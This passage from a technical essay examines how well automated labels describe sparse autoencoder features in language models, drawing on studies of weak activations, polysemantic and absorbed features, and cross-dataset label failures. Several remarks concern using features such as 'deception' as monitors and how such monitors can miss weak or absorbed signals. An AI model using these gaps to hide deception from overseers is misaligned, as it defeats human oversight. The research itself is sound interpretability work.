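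The median band is a poor guide to the median activation, because with bands of equal width, a band containing a handful of strong activations counts as much as one containing thousands of weak ones. In the invented profile, nearly all of the 9,800 weak tokens would probably fall into the bottom few bands, so the 200 strong tokens would determine most of the scores. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they don't think each of their features has only one meaning, and that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

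### Rating the fit from 0 to 3

Most concepts don't have their own character codes. For features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label matched the text at each activation:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token on which the feature fires.
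- 2: it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the label for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Texts with strong activations were rated highly consistent with the labels, but the ratings fell at lower strengths for all four features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The transit feature activated strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

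Such activations might score 1 or 2, but an activation that scores 2 can be as poor a guide to what the text is about as one that scores 0. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on a passage about Alcatraz, the label is related to the passage, but it would be wrong to infer that the passage mentions the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues chose the four features for their straightforward interpretations and say that more abstract features are harder to assess quantitatively. So we can't tell from their ratings whether a label such as "deception" loses its fit faster than one such as "Golden Gate Bridge" as activations weaken. They also applied the same scale to a random selection of features and found them significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons, but this comparison doesn't separate concrete from abstract features.

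*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* draws a harsher conclusion from the same ratings. It estimates by eye from the published chart that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes less than 10 per cent of the feature's activations well, and that Opus rated the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". The estimate is rough, but the objection is sound, because the published ratings are high at strengths that the feature seldom reaches.

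The invented profile has the same shape, and the label's poor fit to weak activations could have several explanations. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or a weaker relation to it. Alternatively, the SAE might not separate features cleanly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that is easier to see at low strengths.

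If a feature labelled "coffee" fires weakly because the model is unsure whether a text is about coffee, the label is right and readers should treat a weak activation as "possibly coffee". If it fires weakly on tea and mugs because they are related to coffee, a broader label such as "hot drinks and café life" might describe it better. If it fires weakly because of interference, rewording the label won't help. The texts can help distinguish the last two cases. Tea and mugs share a theme with coffee, while interference should make the feature fire on texts that have little connection to coffee, each of which strongly activates some other feature with a similar direction.

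### Writing labels from the whole range

Perhaps labellers should see snippets from more of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the snippets. Labels written from the strongest snippets were concise and described those snippets accurately, but did not capture the rest of the distribution. Labels written from random firing snippets covered a wider variety, but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Sampling from each tenth of the distribution could produce labels too broad to be meaningful. Overall, sampling from the whole range gave significantly better scores than using only the top.

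Part of that improvement is unsurprising. Paulo and colleagues score labels as yes-or-no predictions of firing, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. They reason that a feature is nearly always inactive and that most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. This test favours a labeller that has been shown weak activations. The better scores show that the labels cover more firings, but not that they describe the strong activations better.

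The invented profile shows how easily a random sample can miss the top. Forty random activations would include on average 0.8 strong ones, and the chance of getting none at all is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 45\%$$

Only about nine of the 40 would fit the label. A labeller might reasonably look for something the other 31 have in common, and either find a broader theme or write something vague. One label from Paulo and colleagues' procedure covers words for directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". Much ordinary text would fit that description.

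Dividing the activations into equal-sized groups doesn't solve this. The strongest quarter of the invented profile contains 2,500 tokens, of which only 200 are strong, so five random examples from it would include 0.4 strong ones on average. This is presumably why *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to ten of the strongest examples to the five it takes from each quarter. With the invented profile, the labeller would then see about ten strong activations and 20 weak ones, enough to notice both groups.

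When the groups differ, someone has to decide what the label should say. The labeller could write "coffee above 0.5; hot drinks and mornings below", which would be more useful than a single phrase to a reader who can see the activation's strength.

Testing a label involves a similar choice. A random sample of all tokens would reflect the feature's behaviour in ordinary text but contain hardly any firings. When Bricken and colleagues tested labels automatically, they took half of the examples from across the feature's range, then weighted the results to correct for oversampling firing tokens. A researcher can measure recall in the same way, by sampling every strength, measuring recall at each, and weighting the results by how common each strength is. Without the weights, 100 strong and 100 weak activations from the invented profile would give an overall recall of 57.5 per cent instead of 21.5.

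### Are weak activations just noise?

Some researchers would rather discard weak activations than describe them. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful". They observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could improve the fit at low strengths without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant suggests hiding every feature below roughly half its maximum activation. A monitor that raises an alarm only above a feature's 99th percentile of activation also ignores weaker activations.

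The slight overlap between directions gives some support to this view. If the encoder's pattern for "coffee" has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for legal contracts, a contract present at a strength of 1 adds 0.1 to the coffee feature's match. Unless the threshold removes this, the coffee feature will fire weakly on contracts. Such interference would produce many weak false activations and few strong ones.

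A threshold applied to the SAE's output changes only what the researcher sees. The language model's later layers still receive the whole activation, including whatever the weakly active features detected. Hiding these features makes the labels look more accurate without making the model simpler.

The small increase in reconstruction error from removing weak activations is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use them, because the error depends on the square of the activation. Ignoring overlaps with other features, removing an activation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error on that token, and removing one of 0.8 adds 0.64.

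Several weak activations can also be informative together. The Arabic feature's weakest activations raise the probability of Arabic script from 0.13 to 25 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 256. Suppose a second feature were equally informative at its weakest and made its mistakes independently of the first. Then two weak activations on the same token would give odds of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 256 \approx 85 \text{ to } 1$$

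This is a probability of about 99 per cent, roughly what one strong activation gives. The errors of real features probably aren't independent, so the actual gain would be smaller. But a later layer that combines many features could recover information that no single weak activation carries reliably.

A commenter on the same post gives the example of a feature that fits the label "code error" only when it activates most strongly. If the model uses the weaker activations in other computations, removing them would damage its abilities. The commenter adds that "deception" might appear only as weak activations of several other features at once. Bricken and colleagues' third explanation for the Arabic results is similar. If the SAE has no feature for some property, weak activations of other features may be the only trace of it, and a threshold would delete them.

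The commenter also mentions some evidence against this possibility. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The model's handling of errors therefore depends at least partly on this feature. But we can't infer from a strong intervention on one feature what the ordinary weak activations of all the others do.

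Even if the weak activations that don't fit the label *are* noise, a threshold also removes weak activations that do fit it. In the invented profile, keeping only the strong activations raises label recall from 21.5 to 95 per cent, but it discards 1,960 of the 2,150 firings that fit the label, or 91 per cent. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a few reliable examples, but a monitor for coffee would miss most of the cases that the feature detected. Some texts may also have no feature above the threshold. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asks for a graph showing what share of tokens have at least one feature above each percentage of its maximum. If that share were low at 50 per cent, hiding every activation below half of its feature's maximum would leave most of the text without any description.

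### What experiment would decide it?

Researchers could settle much of this by removing the weak activations from the language model itself and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. At one layer, they would take the original activation **x** and subtract only the contributions of the weakly firing features:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{\text{weak } i} a_i\mathbf{d}_i$$

Researchers who test weak activations by removing them should start from **x** rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so that reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. They should remove all the weak activations at once, because testing one feature at a time would miss any information in the sum of those activations. They should also define "weak" relative to each feature's maximum, since scales differ between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, counts a feature as active in one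 model if its maximum exceeds 0.1, and in another only if it exceeds 100.

Any change to an activation might make the predictions slightly worse, so the experiment needs a control. The researchers could subtract a random vector of the same length from each activation. If removing the weak activations did no more damage than this, the case for a threshold would be strong. If it did much more, the model would be using something in them. The researchers could also replace each token's weak activations with those from an unrelated text, which would keep their typical number and size but break their connection with the text. This would show whether it matters *which* features fire weakly.

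That would show whether the model uses weak activations, but not whether the label describes what it uses them for. So the researchers would then take one feature, such as "coffee", and remove its weak activations only from texts that don't fit the label. They would compare the damage with that from a random change of the same size, and repeat the test on texts that do fit.

If only the activations that fit the label mattered, the label would be right and the others could count as noise, although a simple threshold would remove both kinds. If the activations on tea and mugs mattered too, the model would be using the feature for more than coffee. The label's 95 per cent recall at the top would then be weak evidence of the feature's role in the model, and the figures of 21.5 and 31 per cent would be fairer measures of the label. A null result for a single feature would be less conclusive, because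 its weak activations might matter only together with those of other features. The researchers would then need to repeat the test on groups of features that often fire weakly together.

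## What does the label leave out when a feature responds to several things?

The residue is the part of a feature's activation profile that its label doesn't cover. It may have no pattern, or it may be a second meaning as definite as the first. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes several definite second meanings. The researchers used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, labeled by OpenAI's o4-mini. They checked individual features by running short texts through the model and by steering.

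One feature in layer 18 mostly matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage, but not on "portafilter" or "ristretto". When the researchers amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Ronge and colleagues found that a layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". The word "coffee" is a separate token, and the feature did not fire on the coffee terms in a passage about a barista. The label therefore falls short on both precision and recall.

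Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but also on the exposure of a sunset photograph. A feature labelled for the word "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals".

Other labels held up, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases such as "would have". Ronge and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose their examples to warn against hasty generalisation, so their results don't show how often labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying in a method meant for safety-critical uses. That concern is fair if the labels are used in a monitor, but less so if they are used only as hypotheses.

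### Features that share a label

The researchers found over 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, five of them in layer 18. To see whether the labels distinguish these five, they wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "Latte art" for cafés and coffee culture, and compared how strongly each feature fired. The feature with the matching label fired most strongly for only two of the five lists. Guessing would get one right on average. The test is a little harsh because the phrases came without surrounding text, which some features need in order to fire.

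One such feature has the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fires on whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Another coffee feature fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This behavior fits its label better, because the label mentions the origins of coffee. Neither label shows how much the feature depends on context.

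Steering revealed more that the labels leave out. When the researchers turned the layer 18 feature labeled "coffee and its cultural significance" up to a high setting, the output became a jumble of "tea", "estate", "leaf" and "orthodox", words used in tea grading. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee". At the same moderate setting, the first made the model repeat "coffee" incoherently, the second produced fluent sentences about coffee, and the third left the margarita in the output.

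Some labels leave out almost all of a feature's activity. One feature labelled for mentions of climate change fires on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. If one token in 1,000 comes from a text about climate change, the label covers at most about 0.1 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Other features fire far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word. Neither pattern appears in the labels, but steering two of the features that respond to the opening marker still changed the output roughly as their labels suggested.

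### What is wrong with the "coffin" feature?

A label can miss something for different reasons. The "coffin" feature could respond to two unrelated concepts, coffee and coffins. It could respond only to the spelling "coff", which the labeller mistook for something else. Or the label could be at the wrong level of abstraction. If the feature responded to social rituals, for example, it might fire on both coffee shops and funerals, and "coffee" would name only one case.

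Well-chosen words can separate these diagnoses:

| Test word | Mixture of coffee and coffins | Spelling "coff" | Social rituals |
|---|---|---|---|
| espresso | fires | silent | fires |
| casket | fires | silent | fires |
| coffer | silent | fires | silent |
| wedding | silent | silent | fires |

The test with "coffer" works only if the model splits that word into "coff" and "er", which a researcher would have to check.

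The published results favour the view that the feature responds to the spelling "coff" rather than to the drink. The barista passage mentions espresso, latte and a "timeless ritual", but the feature did not activate on any of them. When Ronge and colleagues turned the feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin", a word with a similar meaning but without that spelling. Turning the feature up made the model write about coffee, but this is weak evidence for the label because the prompt was "My favorite drink is" and few other drinks begin with "coff". At the highest setting, the output ended in repetitions of "Coffe".

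A prompt that suits only one of the possible meanings is therefore a weak test. The researchers turned up the "Morocco" feature on two prompts. In a sentence about a North African country, this changed "Algeria" to "Morocco". After "My day starts", it made the model write "in the morning" and never mention Morocco.

However, each of these results is a single generated text, and any small change can lead the model to write something different. At the lowest setting, several coffee features changed what the model wrote about mojitos without introducing any coffee. Researchers could control for this effect by generating many texts with each feature and comparing them with texts steered in a random direction at the same strength.

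The "exposure" feature is harder to diagnose. Turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography, which suggests that the feature responds to the word. It also removed advice about protective glasses from a text about chemical experiments, which suggests a link to hazards. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed. Testing the feature in a language with different words for the two senses would help. German, for example, uses *Belichtung* for exposure in photography but not for exposure to noise. If the feature fired on both *Belichtung* and the German word for exposure to noise, it would be responding to more than the English spelling.

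Ronge and colleagues conclude that features for "coff" and "mor" undermine the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, because the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters. This conclusion seems too strong for "coff".

A feature for "coff" is easy to understand once it has the right label, so the labelling failed there, not the SAE. Even a better labeller might miss the spelling. One feature in layer 1 is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", which covers both meanings but misses the spelling the words share. Rewording would fix a label that is wrong or at the wrong level of abstraction, but it can't turn a true mixture into a single concept.

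### Why SAEs produce mixtures

SAE training can reward features that mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial activations built from five known concepts. Each concept was present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average, and one concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that could use two features on average recovered all five concepts. The researchers started a second SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the concept they tended to occur with.

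In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, they allowed only five active features. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct concepts. Training to reduce the error would therefore favor the trained SAE's features over the correct ones. Allowing 18 active features also produced features that mixed concepts, though many stayed correct.

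Real models don't come with a list of correct concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 features should be active per token in the layers they studied of two small models. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and the researchers infer from what they call a cursory search that most are too sparse.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when mixing pays. Suppose an SAE has only two features for three concepts: coffee, mornings and contracts. Each concept is either present or absent, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. A clean SAE might have one feature for coffee and one for contracts, which gives an error of 1 whenever mornings are present. A mixed SAE replaces the coffee feature with one for coffee and mornings together. It has an error of 1 whenever either occurs without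 the other. The mixed SAE has the lower average error when

$$P(\text{coffee and mornings}) > P(\text{coffee without mornings})$$

In other words, mixing beats this clean SAE if more than half of all coffee texts also involve mornings.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that whether mixing lowers the error depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. If all three concepts were independent and each was present in 60 per cent of texts, every clean SAE would have an average error of 0.6, and the mixed one would have 0.48. If each was present in 10 per cent of texts, and 40 per cent of coffee texts involved mornings, the two would be correlated, but the clean SAE's error would be lower by 0.10 to 0.12. Few real concepts appear in most texts, though, and two rare concepts can pass the one-half threshold only if they are strongly correlated. The calculation also assumes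 that a concept is mixed in fully or not at all, whereas the SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mixed in fractions of a concept.

Coffee and coffins seldom occur together, so an SAE is unlikely to merge them under either account, which further supports the spelling diagnosis. Coffee and cancer are better candidates for merging. Several features in Ronge and colleagues' list have labels about coffee consumption and cancer risk, and one label also mentions marijuana. These features could be mixtures, or they could represent a single topic, epidemiology.

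An SAE with purer features generally needs more active features or reconstructs its input less accurately. In the simplified setting of Mencattini and colleagues, a clean SAE's average error equals the average number of concepts present minus the average number of active features. With 11 concepts present and 5 features active, the error is 6. A mixed SAE can do better because one active feature can stand for two concepts.

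### How much mixing remains?

A higher label score is not a reliable sign of less mixing. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of existing SAEs in which one had no more active features and no more error than the other. Their theory predicts more mixing in the SAE with these tighter limits. For one common type of SAE, the scores from automated labelling suggested the opposite in 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the theory describes the best possible SAE for given limits on active features and error, and real SAEs may fall short of it.

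*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, called an atomic interpretable unit basis. Under this standard, features and concepts should match one to one, with no concept left out. Every feature should activate on some input, but only a few should activate on any given input.

They point out that a test on a small random sample can miss a feature's second meaning, much as it can miss that a label is too broad. If a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 per cent of tokens, the sample will almost never include a mention of Los Angeles that would show the label "Socrates" to be incomplete.

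Zhang and Wang also object to counting every feature equally. In the SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. If those ten features were mixtures in a 4,000-feature SAE and the rest were clean, 99.75 per cent of its features would be clean, but mixtures would still supply 7.8 per cent of the activation on a typical input.

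Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others. An unweighted average of interpretability scores therefore overstates how interpretable an SAE is to someone reading the features active on a text. Sparser SAEs also tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few features.

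### Five labels instead of one

If a feature has several meanings, the labeller could write several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, presented a method for this at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Run a large set of texts through the model and collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent by average activation.
2. Use another model to turn each excerpt into a vector, so that excerpts with similar meanings lie close together, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
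3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short label.

PRISM then scores the labels in two ways. The first score is the average similarity between the five labels, and a low value suggests that the feature is polysemantic. The second is the probability that a text written to fit a label activates the feature more strongly than a random text, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers calculate it by having a language model write ten texts for each label and comparing the feature's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts.

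| | Best single-label method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five column favors PRISM because it reports the highest-scoring of five labels, chosen after scoring, while the other methods get only one attempt. A list is accurate only if every label on it is accurate, so the average is the fairer measure. On average, PRISM roughly ties with the best other method on GPT-2 XL neurons and does worse everywhere else. On the Gemma Scope features, even PRISM's best label scored lower than all three single-label methods, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

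Using five clusters for every feature may be part of the problem. Kopf and colleagues found that more clusters improved the best label but made the average label worse, because the extra clusters split coherent patterns. For one Gemma Scope feature, all five labels described time in different contexts. The similarity score correctly indicated that the feature had one meaning, but the single label "time" would have been more useful to a reader.

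PRISM seems to detect when a feature's labels differ. It gave five very different labels to one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had described as possibly monosemantic. In a small study, seven people rated how well the labels of eight features belonged together, and their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38.

Neither score measures recall, however, so the five labels could still leave out much of what activates the feature. PRISM also uses only the top 1 per cent of excerpts, so it would miss any second meaning that appears only in weaker activations.

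### When does a list stop describing one thing?

PRISM would probably misclassify the "coffin" feature as a mixture, although the single label "coff" describes it. PRISM clusters excerpts by their overall meaning, so it would separate texts about cafés from texts about funerals and give the two groups dissimilar labels, resulting in a low similarity score.

A list describes one thing if its items share a rule that predicts new cases. "Coffeeshop" and "coffin" both begin with "coff", so a reader can predict that the feature will also fire on "coffer". Socrates and Los Angeles suggest no such rule, and adding a third item that happened to appear in the sample wouldn't provide one.

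People may fail to see a rule that the model uses, so researchers also need to look at what the feature does. They could increase its activation in texts about Socrates and in texts about Los Angeles, and record which next words become more likely. If the same words became more likely in both, the model might be treating the two as one thing that English has no name for. If the effects had nothing in common, the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be a list of two separate meanings.

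Adding items to a list can always raise its recall, but the reader can then infer less from each firing. Suppose 60 per cent of a feature's firings are on coffee shops and 40 per cent on coffins. The label "coffee shops or coffins" has perfect recall, but someone who sees the feature fire can be only 60 per cent confident that the text is about coffee shops. A list is much more useful if it gives each item's share of the firings. PRISM's five labels don't include these shares.

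## Does the label carry over to new texts and contexts?

Researchers could find most of the failures described so far by examining the labeller's own texts more closely, but other failures appear only when they apply the label to other kinds of text. A labeller who reads only café reviews and labels a feature "coffee" may be right about every review, but has no evidence yet that the label fits in novels or medical papers.

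### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers encountered this problem before they began training SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Its final layer gives each sentence 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron, they found the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from online novels.

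Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 had its highest values on those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences reported events and opened with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Three labellers who each saw only one of these collections could have written confident labels, but the labels would have had nothing in common.

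To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets made up of a neuron's top ten sentences, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the top-ten sets for randomly chosen directions. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. Each neuron had on average about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

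Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators who see patterns too readily, but mostly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The top sentences for a direction come from the edge of that region, where neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other, and the edge is in a different place for another collection.

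Suppose two numbers describe each sentence, and a direction's value is their sum. In a collection of restaurant reviews, sentences about coffee lie at (3, 0) and sentences about service at (0, 1). In a collection of sports reports, sentences about injuries lie at (0, 3) and sentences about scores at (1, 0). The sentences with the highest value are about coffee in the reviews and about injuries in the sports reports, so the direction would be labeled "coffee" in one collection and "injuries" in the other. Each label would describe its own collection well, although sentences about coffee and sentences about injuries both have a value of 3.

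Some meanings did carry over. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or steadily less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In any one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four. The 1.9 per cent is far more than chance would produce, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in a single collection held in all four.

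SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. Sorting sentences by a neuron's value always produces a top ten, even when none of them are relevant, whereas an SAE feature can fire on nothing in a collection, leaving the labeller no examples to misread. The risk returns when a feature fires in two different collections. Suppose a feature fires on tasting notes such as "hints of cherry and chocolate". A labeller who reads only a coffee roaster's catalogue will write "coffee", and one who reads only a wine magazine will write "wine". Only a labeller who sees both is likely to write "tasting notes", which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

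### New texts that resemble the old ones

Testing a label on a new collection of texts is imprecise because the collection may not mention the concept at all. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a more targeted test. The researchers collect 15 snippets on which a feature fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, and show them to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

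The request to the language model doesn't include the feature's label. In early trials, adding an automated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving the label out also helps distinguish two faults that look the same in a measurement of label precision. If a feature labelled "coffee" fires only on espresso, texts modelled on its snippets will be about espresso, so its sensitivity will be high and a narrower label would fix the problem. If the feature fires on some espresso texts but not on others that look just like them, its sensitivity will be low, and a narrower label won't help unless someone can find what separates the two groups.

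The researchers tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, but chance can't explain this many low scores. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.87, only about seven would score 0.5 or lower.

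The new texts could also be at fault. To check this, human annotators compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with snippets that did activate it, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine activating snippets.

The labeller only reads texts on which the feature fires. These may all fit one simple description, even if the feature misses many other texts that fit it. Scoring tests with random non-firing texts seldom reveal these gaps, just as they seldom reveal that a label is too broad.

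Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The researchers found the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven types, and it remained after they controlled for how often features fire. SAEs that allowed more features to fire at once had higher sensitivity.

These averages exclude 51 per cent of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79 per cent in the million-feature ones. The researchers dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets and features that often stopped firing when the snippets were shortened. The measured decline therefore applies to fairly common features that need little context, and the decline across all features could be larger or smaller.

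### "Starts with S", except for "short"

One cause of low sensitivity is well understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to a word's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, so the obvious label is "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

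The language model can still spell "short". Feature 1085's direction overlaps with the direction for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 fires on other words, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers removed feature 1085's contribution, the model's preference for the right letter dropped far more than when they removed any other feature's. Removing the feature no longer had a significant effect after they took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

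Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it makes both labels wrong. The label "starts with S" leaves out an exception, and "short" leaves out the first-letter information that feature 1085 carries.

Training favours absorption because it lowers the charge for firing. Write **g** for the direction of "starts with S" and **s** for the direction of "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation for "short" is then **g** + **s**, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

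$$\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s} = 1\cdot\mathbf{g} + 1\cdot\mathbf{s} \qquad\text{(two features fire)}$$

$$\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s} = 0\cdot\mathbf{g} + 1\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) \qquad\text{(one feature fires)}$$

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly. In the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 when two features fire, but about 1.41 (√2, the length of the combined direction) when only one does. The two SAEs behave identically on every other word beginning with S, so the one with the exception has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a penalty that ignores length. They also show that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, so training can reach full absorption in small steps.

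They confirmed this with artificial activations built from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the general concept vary in strength, its feature still fired when the specific concept was present, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. Some weak activations may therefore be correct detections that another feature has mostly absorbed.

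The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Their count is probably too low because it includes a case only if none of the general features activate and a single other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling.

Feature splitting is a milder effect than absorption. For example, one SAE has separate features for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and tokens that begin with a capital "L", and a reader can find and label both correctly. The exceptions caused by absorption are individual words, which no reader could guess from the label.

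Feature 6510's activation is still good evidence that a word begins with S, but its inactivity is much weaker evidence that a word doesn't. This difference matters to anyone who treats an inactive "deception" feature as reassurance that a model isn't lying.

Chanin and colleagues left remedies for absorption to future work. One later design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested sets of features, so that a small set must rebuild the activation without the more specific features. Its designers meant it to address problems that arise as SAEs grow, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports that the average sensitivity of its features also falls with size. The design may still reduce absorption, because sensitivity can fall for other reasons.

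The sensitivity test makes it easier to look for such gaps. To find the exception for "short", Chanin and colleagues needed a classifier trained on words whose first letters they knew. There is no equally reliable set of correct answers for "deception", but the sensitivity test needs only example texts. It can easily miss a rare exception, though. If a feature fails to activate on 2 per cent of suitable words, ten new texts, each containing one such word, have only an 18 per cent chance of including an exception.

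### The same word in another sense

A word's meaning can also change with context. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a test called PS-Eval from 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same feature fired most strongly on the word in both contexts. Ideally, this would happen when the senses match and not when they differ.

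They report accuracies of 0.66, 0.51 and 0.52 for public SAEs trained on three models, where guessing would score 0.5. Together with their other figures, these imply roughly the following:

| SAE trained on | Same top feature, same sense | Same top feature, different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature hardly depends on which sense of the word is meant. If a labeller had seen such a feature only in articles about astronauts, the label "outer space" would fit every example they had seen but be wrong for a text about a visit to the dentist.

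The test looks only at the strongest feature, which is a serious limitation. That feature might respond to the word "space" in any sense while a weaker one distinguishes the senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. So the results show that a reader can't assume the strongest feature on a word is specific to one sense, but they don't show that SAEs lack such features.

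In one set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, the top feature differed between senses of a word more often from about the sixth layer onwards. A label that names a sense may therefore be more plausible for a feature in a late layer than for one in an early layer, even when their top examples look alike.

### Wording or meaning?

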